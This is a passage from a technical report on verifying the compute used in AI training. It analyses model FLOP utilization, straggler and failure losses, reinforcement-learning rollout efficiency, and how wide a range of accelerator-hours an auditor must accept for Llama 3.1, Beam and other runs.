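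Meta's utilization range for Llama also leaves out part of the run. It covers three configurations with batches of 16 million tokens, but Meta used smaller batches for the first 2.87 trillion tokens, about 18 percent of the total. If Meta kept the number of chips the same, smaller batches would have meant fewer microbatches, so utilization could have been lower in that period.

### Where the 20 to 60 percent range comes from

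The range of 20 to 60 percent that Erben and colleagues give for language-model training is weaker evidence than it looks. They attribute it to a 2022 work by Sevilla and colleagues, apparently the Epoch AI guide mentioned above, but that guide doesn't give the range. It recommends assuming 30 percent for large language models and lists individual examples, which somebody could have rounded to get the range.

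GPT-3 is near the bottom of the list, at 25 percent. The guide also cites an informal estimate of 10 percent for projects whose developers don't try hard to optimize. The two highest results are from Google. GSPMD, a system for dividing a model's work among chips, reached 62 percent, and LaMDA, a dialogue model that Google trained with GSPMD, reached 56.5 percent.

The guide seems to have been written before Google introduced MFU in the PaLM paper, and at least one of the guide's examples includes recomputation. It cites rates of 43 to 52 percent from researchers at NVIDIA, Stanford and Microsoft. These appear to be the same figures that Google later reduced by a quarter to exclude recomputation. If the 62 percent for GSPMD also included full recomputation, its MFU would be about 47 percent, close to PaLM's.

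Epoch AI puts typical utilization for large distributed runs at around 30 to 50 percent. In the table, DeepSeek-V3, Llama and PaLM fall within that range, and Beam falls below it. No large run in the table has a confirmed MFU near 60 percent. The upper limit matters most to an auditor because it determines the slack, but the evidence for 60 percent is a few old results from one company's chips. Engineers have had several years to improve their software since then, so the auditor can't rule out 60 percent.

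### Slow workers

The pipeline formula assumes that every stage takes the same time. In practice some workers, called stragglers, finish late. The workers have to combine their results at every step, so a single straggler can hold up thousands of others.

The best evidence on how much capacity stragglers waste comes from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis*, studied 3,079 pretraining jobs that ran on one of its clusters between January and May 2024. Each job used at least 128 GPUs, and 3.6 percent used 5,000 or more. The company's monitoring software recorded start and end times for each part of the forward pass, backward pass and communication, by default in a tenth of the training steps.

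The researchers then simulated each job without stragglers. For each type of calculation, they replaced the recorded times with the average, as if the developer had spread the work evenly. For communication they used the median, because a few very long delays would have distorted the average. The simulator worked out when each operation could have started and how long the job would have taken. If T is the simulated time with the original delays and T₀ is the time without stragglers, then

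slowdown S = T ÷ T₀

wasted share of GPU-hours = 1 − 1/S

To test the method, the researchers slowed one worker in a small job. The job took 1.16, 1.40 and 2.03 times as long at three levels of interference, and the simulator's estimates were 1.21, 1.42 and 1.98.

Stragglers wasted 10.4 percent of all the GPU-hours in the study and made 42.5 percent of jobs at least 10 percent slower. More than a tenth of jobs lost at least 21.3 percent of their GPU-hours to stragglers. About 1 percent lost 45 percent or more, so they took at least 1.8 times as long as they would have with evenly distributed work.

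Broken hardware was rarely the main cause. Among jobs that were at least 10 percent slower, the slowest 3 percent of workers explained more than half of the delay in only 1.7 percent of cases. Those cases were severe, with jobs taking about three times as long as they should have. Most of the trouble came from how developers had divided the work:

- **Uneven pipeline stages.** The last stage also has to calculate the model's predictions and the loss. In a test job with nine layers per stage, this calculation took more than nine times as long as one ordinary layer, so the last stage's forward pass took about twice as long as the average. The last stage caused most of the delay in 39.3 percent of jobs.
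- **Uneven text lengths.** For the part of attention that grows with text length, one text of 32,000 tokens requires 32 times as much work as 32 texts of 1,000 tokens. The researchers found signs of this problem in 21.4 percent of the slow jobs, which took 1.34 times as long as they should have on average.
- **Memory clean-up.** Training programs written in Python pause now and then to free memory they no longer need. Each pause can last hundreds of milliseconds, and different workers pause at different steps, so each one holds up the rest. These pauses also grew longer as a job went on, which gradually slowed it down.

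Simple changes recovered much of this time in tests. Moving layers between pipeline stages made one job 9.9 percent faster, and scheduling memory clean-up so that all workers paused together made another 12.6 percent faster. Distributing long texts more evenly raised one job's throughput by 23.9 percent. But the clean-up fix needed separate tuning for every job, and few teams at ByteDance had adopted it. An honest developer can therefore leave a known inefficiency in place because fixing it takes work. But a developer could also hide capacity by distributing the texts more evenly and declaring the old throughput, which would leave about 19 percent of the run's chip time for other work.

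The slowdown was steady from step to step. In jobs that were at least 10 percent slower, the median step had the same slowdown as the overall job, and nine out of ten steps were no more than 6 percent slower than that. A small sample of steps would therefore describe most of the run. A steady slowdown isn't evidence against a hidden job, though, because a hidden job that took the same share of every step would also cause one.

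The 10.4 percent figure won't hold for every training run. Lin and colleagues could analyze only 38.2 percent of the cluster's jobs, representing 56.4 percent of GPU-hours, and they excluded jobs that had restarted more than 15 times. They say they may have underestimated the problem. Their method couldn't properly measure delays within groups of chips that share a matrix multiplication, and none of the jobs divided experts among chips as large mixture-of-experts models usually do. On the other hand, many of the jobs were fairly small, and ByteDance's engineers watched the largest ones more closely. The study found no clear tendency for larger jobs to be affected more.

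ByteDance's study also found that slow communication caused little of the waste. This is consistent with Google's finding that communication limits many expensive jobs, because ByteDance looked for transfers that took longer than usual. Communication that was slow in every step didn't count as a straggler. The company's network also had plenty of spare capacity.

### Failures and restarts

Most large runs are synchronous, so a single broken GPU stops all the others. The software has to detect the failure, find and replace the faulty machine, reconnect the chips and load a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the model and the rest of the training state. The run then has to repeat whatever it did after saving that checkpoint.

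Salpekar and colleagues measured how long these stages took on up to 98,000 GPUs:

- Finding the faulty machine can be quick with good software. Meta's tool collects data from the GPUs every 5 to 20 seconds and analyzes it in under 5. When engineers caused about 1,500 failures on purpose, it picked out the right server in 97.8 percent of cases.
- Getting a replacement took up to five minutes if the job returned all its GPUs and asked for new ones. Keeping spare machines ready avoided most of that delay.
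- Reconnecting the GPUs took 17 seconds with 16,000 of them and about 200 seconds with 98,000.
- The first step after a restart could take several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for a normal step, because the software had to compile programs and prepare data again.

Some failures take much longer to resolve, such as when a faulty chip produces wrong numbers without stopping. In a run on 32,000 GPUs, Meta traced 37 such interruptions to seven machines, and the investigations took several hours to several days. If nobody notices the errors for a while, the developer may have to return to a much older checkpoint.

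The expected loss from ordinary failures depends on four quantities. Let F be the average time between failures, t the time between checkpoints, s the time that training pauses to save one, and r the time from a failure until training resumes. Saving takes up a share s/t of the time. A failure is equally likely at any point between two checkpoints, so on average the run has to repeat t/2 of work, and it also loses the recovery time r. This happens once every F, so

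lost share ≈ s/t + (t/2 + r)/F

The formula is accurate when failures are much less frequent than checkpoints and recovery is short compared with F. Saving more often reduces the repeated work but adds pauses. Setting the derivative with respect to t to zero gives the best interval and the smallest possible loss:

best t = √(2sF)

smallest lost share ≈ √(2s/F) + r/F

The recovery time doesn't affect the best interval, because the run loses r at every failure no matter how recently it saved.

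Failures interrupt a training run more often when it uses more chips. During 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 GPUs, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions, or about one every three hours and one per 50,000 GPU-hours. At the same rate per GPU-hour, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have an interruption every half hour.

### Reconciling two estimates for Llama 3.1

Meta reports that effective training time, the share of elapsed time spent on useful training, was more than 90 percent for Llama 3.1 405B, so the loss could be nearly 10 percent. Erben and colleagues say that GPU failures reduced MFU by only about 1 percent, which appears to be as little as a tenth of that loss.

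The 1 percent comes from Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling*, which uses the formula above without the recovery term. It estimates from the size of the saved data and the speed of Meta's storage that saving a checkpoint took 2.43 seconds. With a failure about every three hours, the best interval between checkpoints would be just under 4 minutes. Saving checkpoints and repeating work would then each take 1.05 percent of the time, a total of 2.1 percent.

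Losing 2.1 percent of the time lowers average utilization from 41 percent to 40.1 percent. The 1 percent in the European study is this drop of 0.9 percentage points, rounded up. As a share of chip time, the loss is twice as large.

The missing recovery time accounts for most of the remaining gap. Epoch AI separately estimates that loading a checkpoint would have taken about 5 minutes. With a failure every 183 minutes, this adds 2.7 percent and brings the total to just under 5 percent. A recovery time of 10 minutes would bring it to about 7.6 percent. Meta also had 47 planned interruptions, such as for software updates, and may have saved checkpoints less often than ideal. The loss would have reached 10 percent of the 54 days if the 466 interruptions had averaged nearly 17 minutes each. The two estimates are therefore compatible, but an auditor who needs the whole loss should start from Meta's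 figure. That figure is only a lower limit on effective training time, so the actual loss could have been anywhere up to 10 percent.

The formula also helps to test a developer's explanation for extra arithmetic. In the earlier example, a developer's chips executed 1.5 times the declared FLOP, possibly because the developer had repeated one step in eight after failures. At Llama's failure rate, repeating that many steps would require checkpoints about 40 minutes apart. A well-run cluster could save ten times as often, and the timestamps on the saved files would show whether this cluster did.

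### Newer and larger clusters

Effective training time has since improved at moderate scale. Salpekar and colleagues report 95 to 97 percent for a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs, twice as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1. The job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, which is about one every two and a half hours with eight GPUs per server. It lost 5 to 8 minutes per interruption on average.

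They calculate that ordinary synchronous training on 100,000 GPUs would have an effective training time of only 44 percent. A failure would occur every 18 minutes and recovery would take 10, leaving 8 minutes for training. The calculation excludes time spent saving checkpoints and repeating lost work. If saving checkpoints took as long as in the estimate for Llama, the share would fall to about 40 percent.

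The 18-minute interval between failures seems pessimistic next to the researchers' data. At the interruption rate of the 32,000-GPU job, a 100,000-GPU job would be interrupted about every 50 minutes, and a 10-minute recovery would leave an effective training time of about 80 percent. The researchers describe the 18 minutes as an estimate in one place and as production data in another. Larger clusters may well fail more often per server, since they have more network equipment and often newer machines. But without the failure log, an auditor choosing between 44 and 80 percent could be off by nearly a factor of two.

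Meta's system lets most of the cluster keep training when a GPU fails. It divides the GPUs into groups that each train a copy of the model, so only the failed GPU's group has to restart. The other groups continue without it and update its copy when it returns. In a test with 98,000 GPUs, this reduced the pause from 10 minutes to 3, which Meta calculates would raise effective training time to 80 percent. Tests on 256 GPUs suggested that the missing groups did little harm to the finished model.

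When a failure stops a synchronous run, the log shows a gap. A run that can continue with one group missing instead processes less data until the group recovers. If the developer calculates MFU over all the allocated chips, some of the loss from failures then counts as low MFU.

Epoch AI is much more optimistic about large clusters, concluding that checkpoints on ordinary storage would work up to about 70 million GPUs and that keeping copies in the memory of other GPUs would extend the limit further. These limits come from comparing the time between failures with the time needed to save a checkpoint. A synchronous run that took 10 minutes to recover from each failure would stop making progress at about 300,000 GPUs, where a failure would come every 10 minutes. Epoch AI's conclusion therefore depends on recovery becoming almost instant, or on the rest of the cluster continuing to train, as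 in Meta's system.

Developers can also protect a run against failures by doing the same work more than once. In *SPARe*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose giving several groups of chips overlapping shares of the data, so that if one group fails, the others already have its results. In simulations of up to 600,000 GPUs, this method cut training time by 40 to 50 percent compared with ordinary duplication, with a computation overhead of two to three times. If a developer used such a system, its chips could execute at least twice the model FLOP of an honestly declared run, far more than recomputation can explain. An auditor would have to confirm that the extra computation duplicated the declared work.

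### From MFU to end-to-end utilization

To compare a finished run with a cluster's billing records, the auditor needs end-to-end utilization, which is the model FLOP of the finished run divided by what all its allocated accelerator-hours could have done at peak. If a developer measured MFU during normal running, then

end-to-end utilization ≈ MFU × effective training time

For Llama 3.1 405B, an MFU of 41 percent and an effective training time of 90 percent would give an overall utilization of about 37 percent, if both held for the whole run. The model's 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP would then need 29 million accelerator-hours, compared with 27.5 million if effective training time was 95 percent. Meta's statement of "higher than 90%" is consistent with both, so that wording alone leaves an uncertainty of 1.5 million accelerator-hours.

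Reflection AI's two figures for Beam imply an effective training time of about 86 percent. Because both percentages are rounded, the true value could be between 81 and 90 percent. The average may also include periods when the run was slow but hadn't stopped.

The main danger in combining these figures is counting a loss twice:

| Loss | In the MFU of a typical step? | In end-to-end utilization? |
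|---|---|---|
| Memory, communication, pipeline idling, uneven routing, lower clocks | Yes | Yes |
| Stragglers that slow every step | Yes | Yes |
| Occasional very slow steps | Only if the developer averages over all steps | Yes |
| Pauses to save checkpoints | Usually not | Yes |
| Detecting a failure and recovering from it | Usually not | Yes |
| Work repeated after a failure | Usually not | Yes |
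| Idle spare machines | Usually not | Yes, if allocated to the run |

Losses from stragglers are the easiest to miscount. If a developer reports an MFU of 40 percent and an effective training time of 95 percent, end-to-end utilization is 38 percent. An auditor who had read the ByteDance study might deduct another 10.4 percent for stragglers and arrive at 34 percent, but the 40 percent MFU already reflects the slow steps. The developer could then use about 10 percent of the run's accelerator-hours without having to explain them.

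Repeated work can cause the opposite error. A repeated step looks like any other in a throughput log, so a developer who adds up all the tokens in the log will count some of them twice. The correct count includes only the tokens that went into the finished model.

Google has a measure that sorts these losses by cause. Wongpanich and colleagues call it ML Productivity Goodput and define it as the product of three fractions:

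ML Productivity Goodput = scheduling goodput × runtime goodput × program goodput

Scheduling goodput is the share of the fleet's chip time in which a job has all the chips it needs at once. If a job needs 1,000 chips and has only 999, the time it spends waiting for the last one doesn't count. Runtime goodput is the share of that time in which the job makes progress that it later saves in a checkpoint. It excludes startup, waiting for data and work that a failure wipes out. Program goodput is the time the calculation would take at peak speed divided by the time it actually took, so it is close to MFU.

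If scheduling goodput is 95 percent, runtime goodput is 90 percent and program goodput is 40 percent, their product is about 34 percent. Google reports scheduling goodput above 95 percent for jobs of every size, but it reports runtime goodput mainly as changes over time, so its runtime results don't provide a typical value for other companies' clusters.

Google's goodput measure is useful for compute accounting because it starts from the capacity of the whole fleet, including idle chips, whereas end-to-end utilization covers only the hours allocated to one run. An auditor who knows a cluster's total capacity but has utilization figures only for its declared runs still has to account for the hours between jobs. Google's definition of progress is also stricter than a count of operations. If a failure wipes out ten minutes of training, runtime goodput excludes that time, but a count of hardware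 FLOP includes the arithmetic because the chips did perform it.

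## Utilization when a model generates its own training data

Reinforcement learning can now take more chip time than pretraining. Reflection AI pretrained Beam on 6,144 of NVIDIA's GB300 GPUs for 21.9 days, or 3.2 million accelerator-hours. The reinforcement learning that followed used up to about 10,500 GPUs of the same type for about four weeks, which comes to as much as 7 million. (The pretraining total is well above the 2.3 million hours calculated earlier from Beam's average MFU of 18 percent, mainly because that average covers only the steps that the chips executed. The run made lasting progress during only 77 percent of the 21.9 days, a lower share than the two MFU figures had suggested.)

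Chip time is also harder to predict from the training recipe for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. Pretraining repeats one kind of step on existing text, whereas in reinforcement learning the model must first generate the text. Generation uses the chips so differently that two honest developers can need very different amounts of time for the same rollouts.

### Three phases with different workloads

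Each step of reinforcement learning has three phases: generating rollouts, which are the model's attempts at a set of problems; scoring them with a test program or another model; and updating the weights. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method, the model attempts each problem several times, and the update raises the probability of attempts that scored above that problem's average.

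The amount of arithmetic is easy to estimate. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts one forward pass to generate the rollouts, one forward pass through a reference model, and an ordinary training pass. The reference model is a fixed copy that some methods use to stop the new model from drifting too far. With N active parameters and D rollout tokens,

C = 2ND + 2ND + 6ND = 10ND

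or 8ND without a reference model. Generation is therefore only a fifth or a quarter of the arithmetic.

Generation takes up most of the training time. In *History Rhymes*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the phases for 32-billion-parameter models trained with the open-source framework veRL. With rollouts of up to 16,000 tokens, generation took 84 percent of the time for a model trained on code and 91 percent for one trained on mathematics. With a limit of 32,000 tokens or more, it took over 95 percent. *TAILROLL* (2026) reports a lower share, 50 to 76 percent, for other workloads. Scoring is usually the smallest part. According to *RollPacker* (2025), scoring and the reference model together typically take less than 15 percent of the time when a model trains on reasoning problems.

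### How memory bandwidth limits generation

When a model generates text, the chip has to read all the model's weights from memory for every token, because it can't start on the next token until it has produced the current one. In pretraining, the whole text is available from the start, so the chip can read the weights once for thousands of tokens.

Serving software, the program that runs a model to generate text, reduces this cost by working on many sequences at once. Suppose that it adds one token to each of B sequences, using a dense model with N parameters in BF16, which takes two bytes per parameter:

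bytes read = 2N

FLOP = 2N × B

FLOP per byte = B

As the previous section explained, an H100 has to do about 295 FLOP per byte to reach its BF16 peak. For B up to 295, therefore,

MFU ≤ B ÷ 295

When a model generates text, the time it takes to read the weights from memory limits utilization. For a 32-billion-parameter model on one H100, reading the 64 billion bytes of weights takes at least 19 milliseconds, whether the chip produces 8 tokens in that time or 128. Utilization therefore can't exceed 3 percent when each copy of the model generates 8 sequences at once, 11 percent with 32 sequences, or 43 percent with 128. Dividing the model among several chips doesn't change these limits, because each chip then reads fewer bytes and does fewer operations in the same proportion.

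The formula leaves out the stored attention data, known as the KV cache. To relate a new token to the earlier ones, the chip keeps some numbers for every earlier token and reads them all back at each step. Unlike the weights, this data is different for every sequence, so a larger batch doesn't spread the cost. If the cache takes κ bytes per token and the sequences are T tokens long, the limit becomes

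MFU ≤ (B ÷ 295) × 2N ÷ (2N + BTκ)

Suppose that the 32-billion-parameter model stores 250,000 bytes per token, which is plausible for a model of this size. With 128 sequences of 10,000 tokens each, the chips read 320 billion bytes of stored attention data on top of the 64 billion bytes of weights, and the limit falls from 43 percent to 7 percent. Making the batch larger hardly helps. At that length no batch size could raise the limit above 9 percent, and the cache would soon fill the chips' memory anyway. (Attention also adds some arithmetic, which *CCL-Bench 1.0* includes in its formula for inference, but proportionally much less than it adds to the reading.)

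Utilization tends to be even lower for a mixture-of-experts model. Each sequence uses only a few experts, but the sequences in a large batch together use nearly all of them, so the chips read almost the whole model and do arithmetic for only the active part. Beam uses only about 5 percent of its 501.3 billion parameters for each token. With 128 sequences on H100s, its utilization would be at most about 2 percent, before counting any stored attention data. Developers can compensate by spreading one copy of the model over many chips and giving it far more sequences.

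Shorter number formats increase throughput by reducing the bytes to read. Reflection AI tested the finished Beam model on NVIDIA B300 GPUs at 50 tokens per second per user. Compared with BF16 on eight GPUs, an FP8 version on four produced 1.6 times as many tokens per GPU, and a version with its experts in 4-bit NVFP4 produced 6.0 times as many. Part of the gain came from fitting the model on fewer GPUs. An auditor who didn't know which version generated the rollouts could misjudge their chip time by a factor of several.

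*Simulate Before You Scale* (2026), which describes a planning tool for language-model services, uses an MFU of 30 percent for generation on an H100, 18 percent on an A100 and 8 percent on an L40S. For processing a prompt, where the chip can handle many tokens in parallel, it uses 45, 38 and 32 percent. These are fixed settings based on published benchmarks, so an auditor who assumed one of them for a particular job would be right only by luck. By the simple limit above, reaching 30 percent on an H100 would require at least 89 sequences per copy of the model.

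### Waiting for the longest rollouts

The batch size at the start of a step is also a poor guide to the average, because rollouts finish at very different times. In *TAILROLL*'s measurements, the median request took 5 seconds, while the slowest 1 percent took at least 86 seconds. *DORA* (2026) distinguishes two ways long rollouts waste capacity. On the chips still generating them, B shrinks as the shorter rollouts finish, which lowers the bandwidth limit. Other chips have finished all their rollouts and are idle.

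In a synchronous design, every rollout has to be finished before training starts. The idle share of the rollout phase is then

1 − (average finishing time ÷ longest finishing time)

where the average is over the copies of the model that generate text. If the copies finish on average after 6 minutes and the last one after 10, 40 percent of the chip time in that phase is lost. *TAILROLL* found idle shares of 17 to 57 percent across its workloads. On the 64 GPUs that He and colleagues monitored during the training of a 32-billion-parameter model, the first GPU to finish then sat idle for about 76 percent of the rollout phase.

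In *TIDE*, Jacob, Borjigin-Wang and colleagues (2026) separated the two kinds of loss. They measured how long a single GPU took to generate all of a step's rollouts, a setup that keeps the batch as large as possible for as long as possible. They added the measured time for training and weight transfer, then compared the total with the time actually taken by a synchronous system, in which all the GPUs alternated between generating and training.

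A run that taught an 8-billion-parameter model mathematics on eight H200s lost 15.2 percent of its GPU-hours to idle GPUs, 8.4 percent to shrinking batches, and 1.3 percent to switching between phases. The remaining 75.1 percent would have been enough for the same work. For a 7-billion-parameter model learning to write database queries, the three losses totaled 43.4 percent on one set of GPUs and 21.6 percent on another. An auditor who knew only the recipe therefore couldn't have determined whether about a fifth or more than two fifths of the time was wasted. The true waste was probably larger in all these cases, because the calculation assumes that no GPU time was wasted during the training phase.

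Jacob and colleagues then recovered some of the time without changing what the model learned. Training on finished rollouts can begin while others are still running, as long as the weights don't change until the whole batch is done. Their system also moves the last unfinished rollouts onto fewer GPUs, which keeps B higher there and frees the rest to start training. It ran up to 1.36 times as fast as the synchronous baseline.

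Idle time also changes over the course of a run. In the training run that He and colleagues studied, the average rollout grew from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens within 320 steps as the model learned to reason for longer. A small sample of steps was representative of ByteDance's pretraining jobs, but a sample from the first hours of a reinforcement-learning run could lead to a large underestimate of the chip time for the rest.

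### Waiting for tools and test environments

Developers increasingly train models as agents, which work through a task over many turns and use tools such as a command line or a web browser. The tools run in sandboxes, isolated computing environments that usually need only ordinary processors, not accelerators. A rollout stops generating whenever it waits for a tool.

Serving software can fill these gaps with other rollouts, as *MCP-Universe RL* (2026) describes. If a typical turn takes 10 seconds of generation and 5 seconds of waiting, keeping 32 sequences generating requires about 48 rollouts in progress. But waiting rollouts may keep their stored attention data, so memory can run out before the gaps are filled. Slow tools are less visible but still do harm in asynchronous training, where generation continues while the model trains. *Sandman* (2026), a paper on a sandbox service, notes that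 a waiting rollout still takes up one of the places for rollouts in progress.

Sometimes the environment becomes the main bottleneck. *RollArt* (2025) compares five normal training steps with five in which some environments failed. When environments timed out, the average time rose to 513 seconds, and resetting them took 78 percent of the rollout phase. An auditor couldn't have predicted this from the model, the data or the GPUs. A developer could also falsely blame slow environments for chip time it used for something else, and the auditor would need the sandbox logs to check the claim.

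Tools also slow down generation because the model has to process their output. This step, called prefill, interrupts the sequences being generated on the same chips. *PEARL* (2026) measured a mixture-of-experts model with about 3 billion active parameters on programming tasks. The model generated around 400 tokens per second per GPU, and fewer whenever a new tool result arrived. At 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, 400 tokens per second is 2.4 trillion FLOP/s, or about 0.25 percent of an H100's BF16 peak.

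Each turn of Beam's rollouts sent the whole conversation so far back to the model. The serving software could reuse stored data for more than 94 percent of it. Even excluding the reused portion, Reflection AI reports that the chips processed more input tokens than they generated for much of the run. Some of that input was text they had already processed. Stored attention data depends on the weights, so when the weights changed during a rollout, the software recomputed the data for the whole conversation at the next turn. The 8ND formula misses this repetition because it counts each token's forward pass during generation only once.

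### Running generation and training at the same time

Many systems assign some chips to generation and others to training. If these two groups take turns, one of them is always idle. Let R be the time for generating and scoring a batch and L the time for training on it. Taking turns requires R + L per step, while perfect overlap requires only the longer of the two, so

speed-up ≤ (R + L) ÷ max(R, L)

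This is at most 2, when R and L are equal.

In *ThunderSync*, Kang, Kang and colleagues (2026) measured a case close to that limit. They trained a 27-billion-parameter model on programming tasks with eight B200s, four for generation and four for training. In the synchronous baseline, a step took about 1,314 seconds. The training GPUs waited 650 seconds for the rollouts and their scores, worked for 646, and took about 17 more to send the new weights to the generation GPUs, so they were idle for 49.5 percent of each step.

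The usual remedy is asynchronous training, in which the chips generate the next batch while training on the current one, so some rollouts come from slightly outdated weights. Kang and colleagues' system avoids outdated weights by computing each rollout's gradient as soon as its score arrives and changing the weights only at the end of the batch. In theory the update is the same as in the synchronous baseline. A step took 688 seconds, 1.91 times as fast as the baseline with the same model, workload and GPUs.

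The table gives the average MFU of the training GPUs over a complete step of GRPO, including the time they spent waiting.

| Model | GPUs | Synchronous | Asynchronous | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion parameters | 8 B200 | 24.0% | 45.4% | 1.89 |
| 27 billion parameters | 8 H200 | 31.3% | 50.4% | 1.61 |
| 31 billion parameters, about 3 billion active | 8 B200 | 12.2% | 19.8% | 1.62 |

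The gain was smaller in the last two rows because one group of GPUs had much more work than the other. Training took longer than generation on the H200s, while generation took longer for the mixture-of-experts model. The speed-ups are also relative to a weak baseline, which leaves half of its chips waiting. A developer could instead have used all eight GPUs for each phase in turn, as in the systems Jacob and colleagues measured.

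These percentages cover only the training GPUs, which are half the chips. If the training GPUs did 6 FLOP per parameter per token, and the generating GPUs processed every token once at 2 FLOP per parameter, then the generating GPUs had a third of the training GPUs' MFU. The 27-billion-parameter model's average utilization across all eight B200s would then be about 16 percent in the synchronous baseline and 31 percent in the fastest system.

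The choice of hours matters even more for figures from veRL, which supplied the synchronous and asynchronous baselines for GRPO. According to *Planner-R1* (2025), the MFU that veRL reports covers only the weight updates and excludes generation and the reference model. The training GPUs in the synchronous baseline must have had an MFU of about 49 percent while they were working. A developer could truthfully report that figure even though the run's eight GPUs together averaged 16 percent.

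Switching to asynchronous training changes the training recipe and can affect the result. With a budget of 128 GPU-hours, Kang and colleagues' system solved 1.3 to 2.5 percentage points more of the test tasks than the asynchronous version. Many developers seem to accept the lower score. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that DeepSeek now uses asynchronous generation for nearly all its reinforcement learning, with both phases sharing the same chips.

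Asynchronous designs still leave some idle time. *ReFlow* (2026) attributes much of it to fixed settings, such as the number of chips assigned to each phase, which can't suit a whole run if rollout lengths keep changing. Reflection AI resized the training group several times during Beam's run, and the number of generating GPUs per training GPU varied from 3.9 to 5.4. At its largest scale, the run used 8,576 GPUs for generation and 1,920 for training. If each token had passed through the generating GPUs once, each of those GPUs would have done arithmetic at about a thirteenth of the speed of a training GPU. The real gap was smaller because the generating GPUs processed many tokens more than once.

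The training phase can be inefficient too, because rollouts are long. Reflection AI's MFU fell from 21 percent in pretraining to 13.7 percent when it trained Beam on texts of up to 32,000 tokens, and to 7.7 percent at 512,000. Some of that drop occurs because the company doesn't count attention operations. It also used full recomputation for reinforcement learning on long rollouts, which it hadn't needed in pretraining.

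### The chip time for one fixed set of rollouts

Suppose that a developer declares a billion tokens of rollouts from a dense 32-billion-parameter model, trained on H100s in BF16 without a reference model. The arithmetic is 8ND, or 2.56 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which would take 72 accelerator-hours at peak. Assume that the updates run at an MFU of 40 percent, so that they take 135 hours, and that generation runs exactly at its bandwidth limit. The totals then depend on the batch size and on the length of the rollouts:

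| Sequences per copy of the model | Hours if rollouts are short | Hours if sequences average 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 800 | 1,000 |
| 32 | 300 | 510 |
| 128 | 180 | 380 |

The long-rollout column again uses 250,000 bytes of stored attention data per token. A sequence that grows steadily to 20,000 tokens averages 10,000 while the model generates it. Batch size alone changes the total by a factor of about 4.5 for short rollouts and 2.6 for long ones. Real runs would take longer than the table indicates because no system fully reaches the bandwidth limit.

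Serving software can change these totals considerably. In speculative decoding, a method that needs little compute guesses several tokens ahead, and the model checks all the guesses in one pass, so it reads its weights once for several tokens. *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026) reports that this made generation 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast in two training set-ups, with no visible effect on the trained model's accuracy. In the case with 32 long sequences, making generation 1.77 times as fast would reduce the total from 510 hours to about 350. The chips would also process the wrong guesses in that shorter time, so hardware FLOP would rise above 8ND.

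A synchronous design could instead increase the hours in the same case. If idle time made up 30 percent of the total, as in the worst of Jacob and colleagues' measurements, 510 hours would become about 730. The developer would have generated the same number of tokens, with the same lengths and batch size, and trained on them in the same way, whether the total was 350 or 730 hours. That factor of two agrees fairly well with experiments. Kang and colleagues made a whole step 1.91 times as fast, and He and colleagues report gains of up to 2.6 times over existing systems from better scheduling and from guessing tokens based on earlier answers to the same problem.

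If the auditor knows only the model and the number of tokens, the range is much wider. A developer with long rollouts, small batches and 30 percent idle time would need about 1,400 hours, nearly four times the table's best case of 380 hours for long rollouts. For short rollouts, the ratio is more than six. These ratios may be slightly too high, because small batches and idle chips often have the same cause, and an average batch size can already reflect some of the idle time. They still exceed the factor of three between 20 and 60 percent utilization in pretraining.

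To explain where a run falls in this range, a developer would have to declare how many sequences each copy of the model generated at once, averaged over the whole phase, and how rollout lengths were distributed at different points in the run. The auditor would also need to know the serving software, its number format, any use of speculative decoding, how chips were divided between generation and training, and whether the two overlapped. For agents, the developer would also have to declare the time spent waiting for tools. The token count has to include rollouts that the developer never trained on. He and colleagues note that fully asynchronous systems discard rollouts that have become too outdated, and the chips spent just as long generating those.

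## How wide the plausible range becomes

To turn a utilization into chip time, an auditor divides the model FLOP of the declared run by what one accelerator delivers in an hour:

accelerator-hours = model FLOP ÷ (peak throughput × 3,600 × utilization)

The auditor's utilization assumption doesn't change model FLOP or peak throughput, so the ratio of the longest plausible time to the shortest equals the ratio of the highest plausible utilization to the lowest. For a utilization range of 20 to 60 percent, that ratio is 3.

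Training Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would require 10.7 million accelerator-hours on H100s running at their full BF16 peak. The run would need 53 million hours at 20 percent utilization, 27 million at 40 percent, and 18 million at 60 percent. An auditor who knew only the model and the type of chip would have to accept any total between 18 and 53 million. If the run actually achieved 60 percent, a developer who reported 53 million hours could have used two thirds of them for something else.

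### The hours Meta reported

In its model card for Llama 3.1, Meta reports that training the 405-billion-parameter model took 30.84 million GPU-hours, or about 78 days on 16,384 H100s. At peak throughput, the same training would have taken 10.7 million GPU-hours, so end-to-end utilization was 35 percent.

Earlier, an MFU of 41 percent and an effective training time of 90 percent gave an estimated utilization of 37 percent, which would have required only 29 million hours. The difference of nearly 2 million hours probably comes from how Meta counted operations. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that MFU was still 38 percent when Meta trained on texts of 131,072 tokens. At that length, attention adds about 65 percent to the 6N count, even under the causal convention. If Meta had left attention out of its count, MFU should have fallen to about 25 percent, so Meta must have included it.

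The total that matches Meta's MFU is then the more detailed count of 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which takes 11.4 million accelerator-hours at peak. Dividing by the same 41 and 90 percent gives 30.9 million hours, almost exactly what Meta reported. The agreement is partly luck, since the 90 percent is only a lower limit and Meta didn't specify whether the hours include post-training. Still, pairing an MFU with the wrong count can by itself produce an apparent gap of 2 million accelerator-hours.

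Meta also lists 7.0 million hours for its 70-billion-parameter model and 1.46 million for its 8-billion-parameter model. Both were trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so the 6ND formula gives end-to-end utilizations of 25 and 14 percent, respectively. Including attention would add a few percentage points to each. An auditor who assumed that the smallest model ran as efficiently as the largest would have found 60 percent of its hours unexplained. Meta presumably had less reason to tune the smaller runs, which together used about a fifth of the total hours.

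### The unaccounted share

Suppose that a developer declares C model FLOP and the cluster spent H accelerator-hours, each worth P FLOP at peak. The claimed utilization is then

claimed = C ÷ (H × P)

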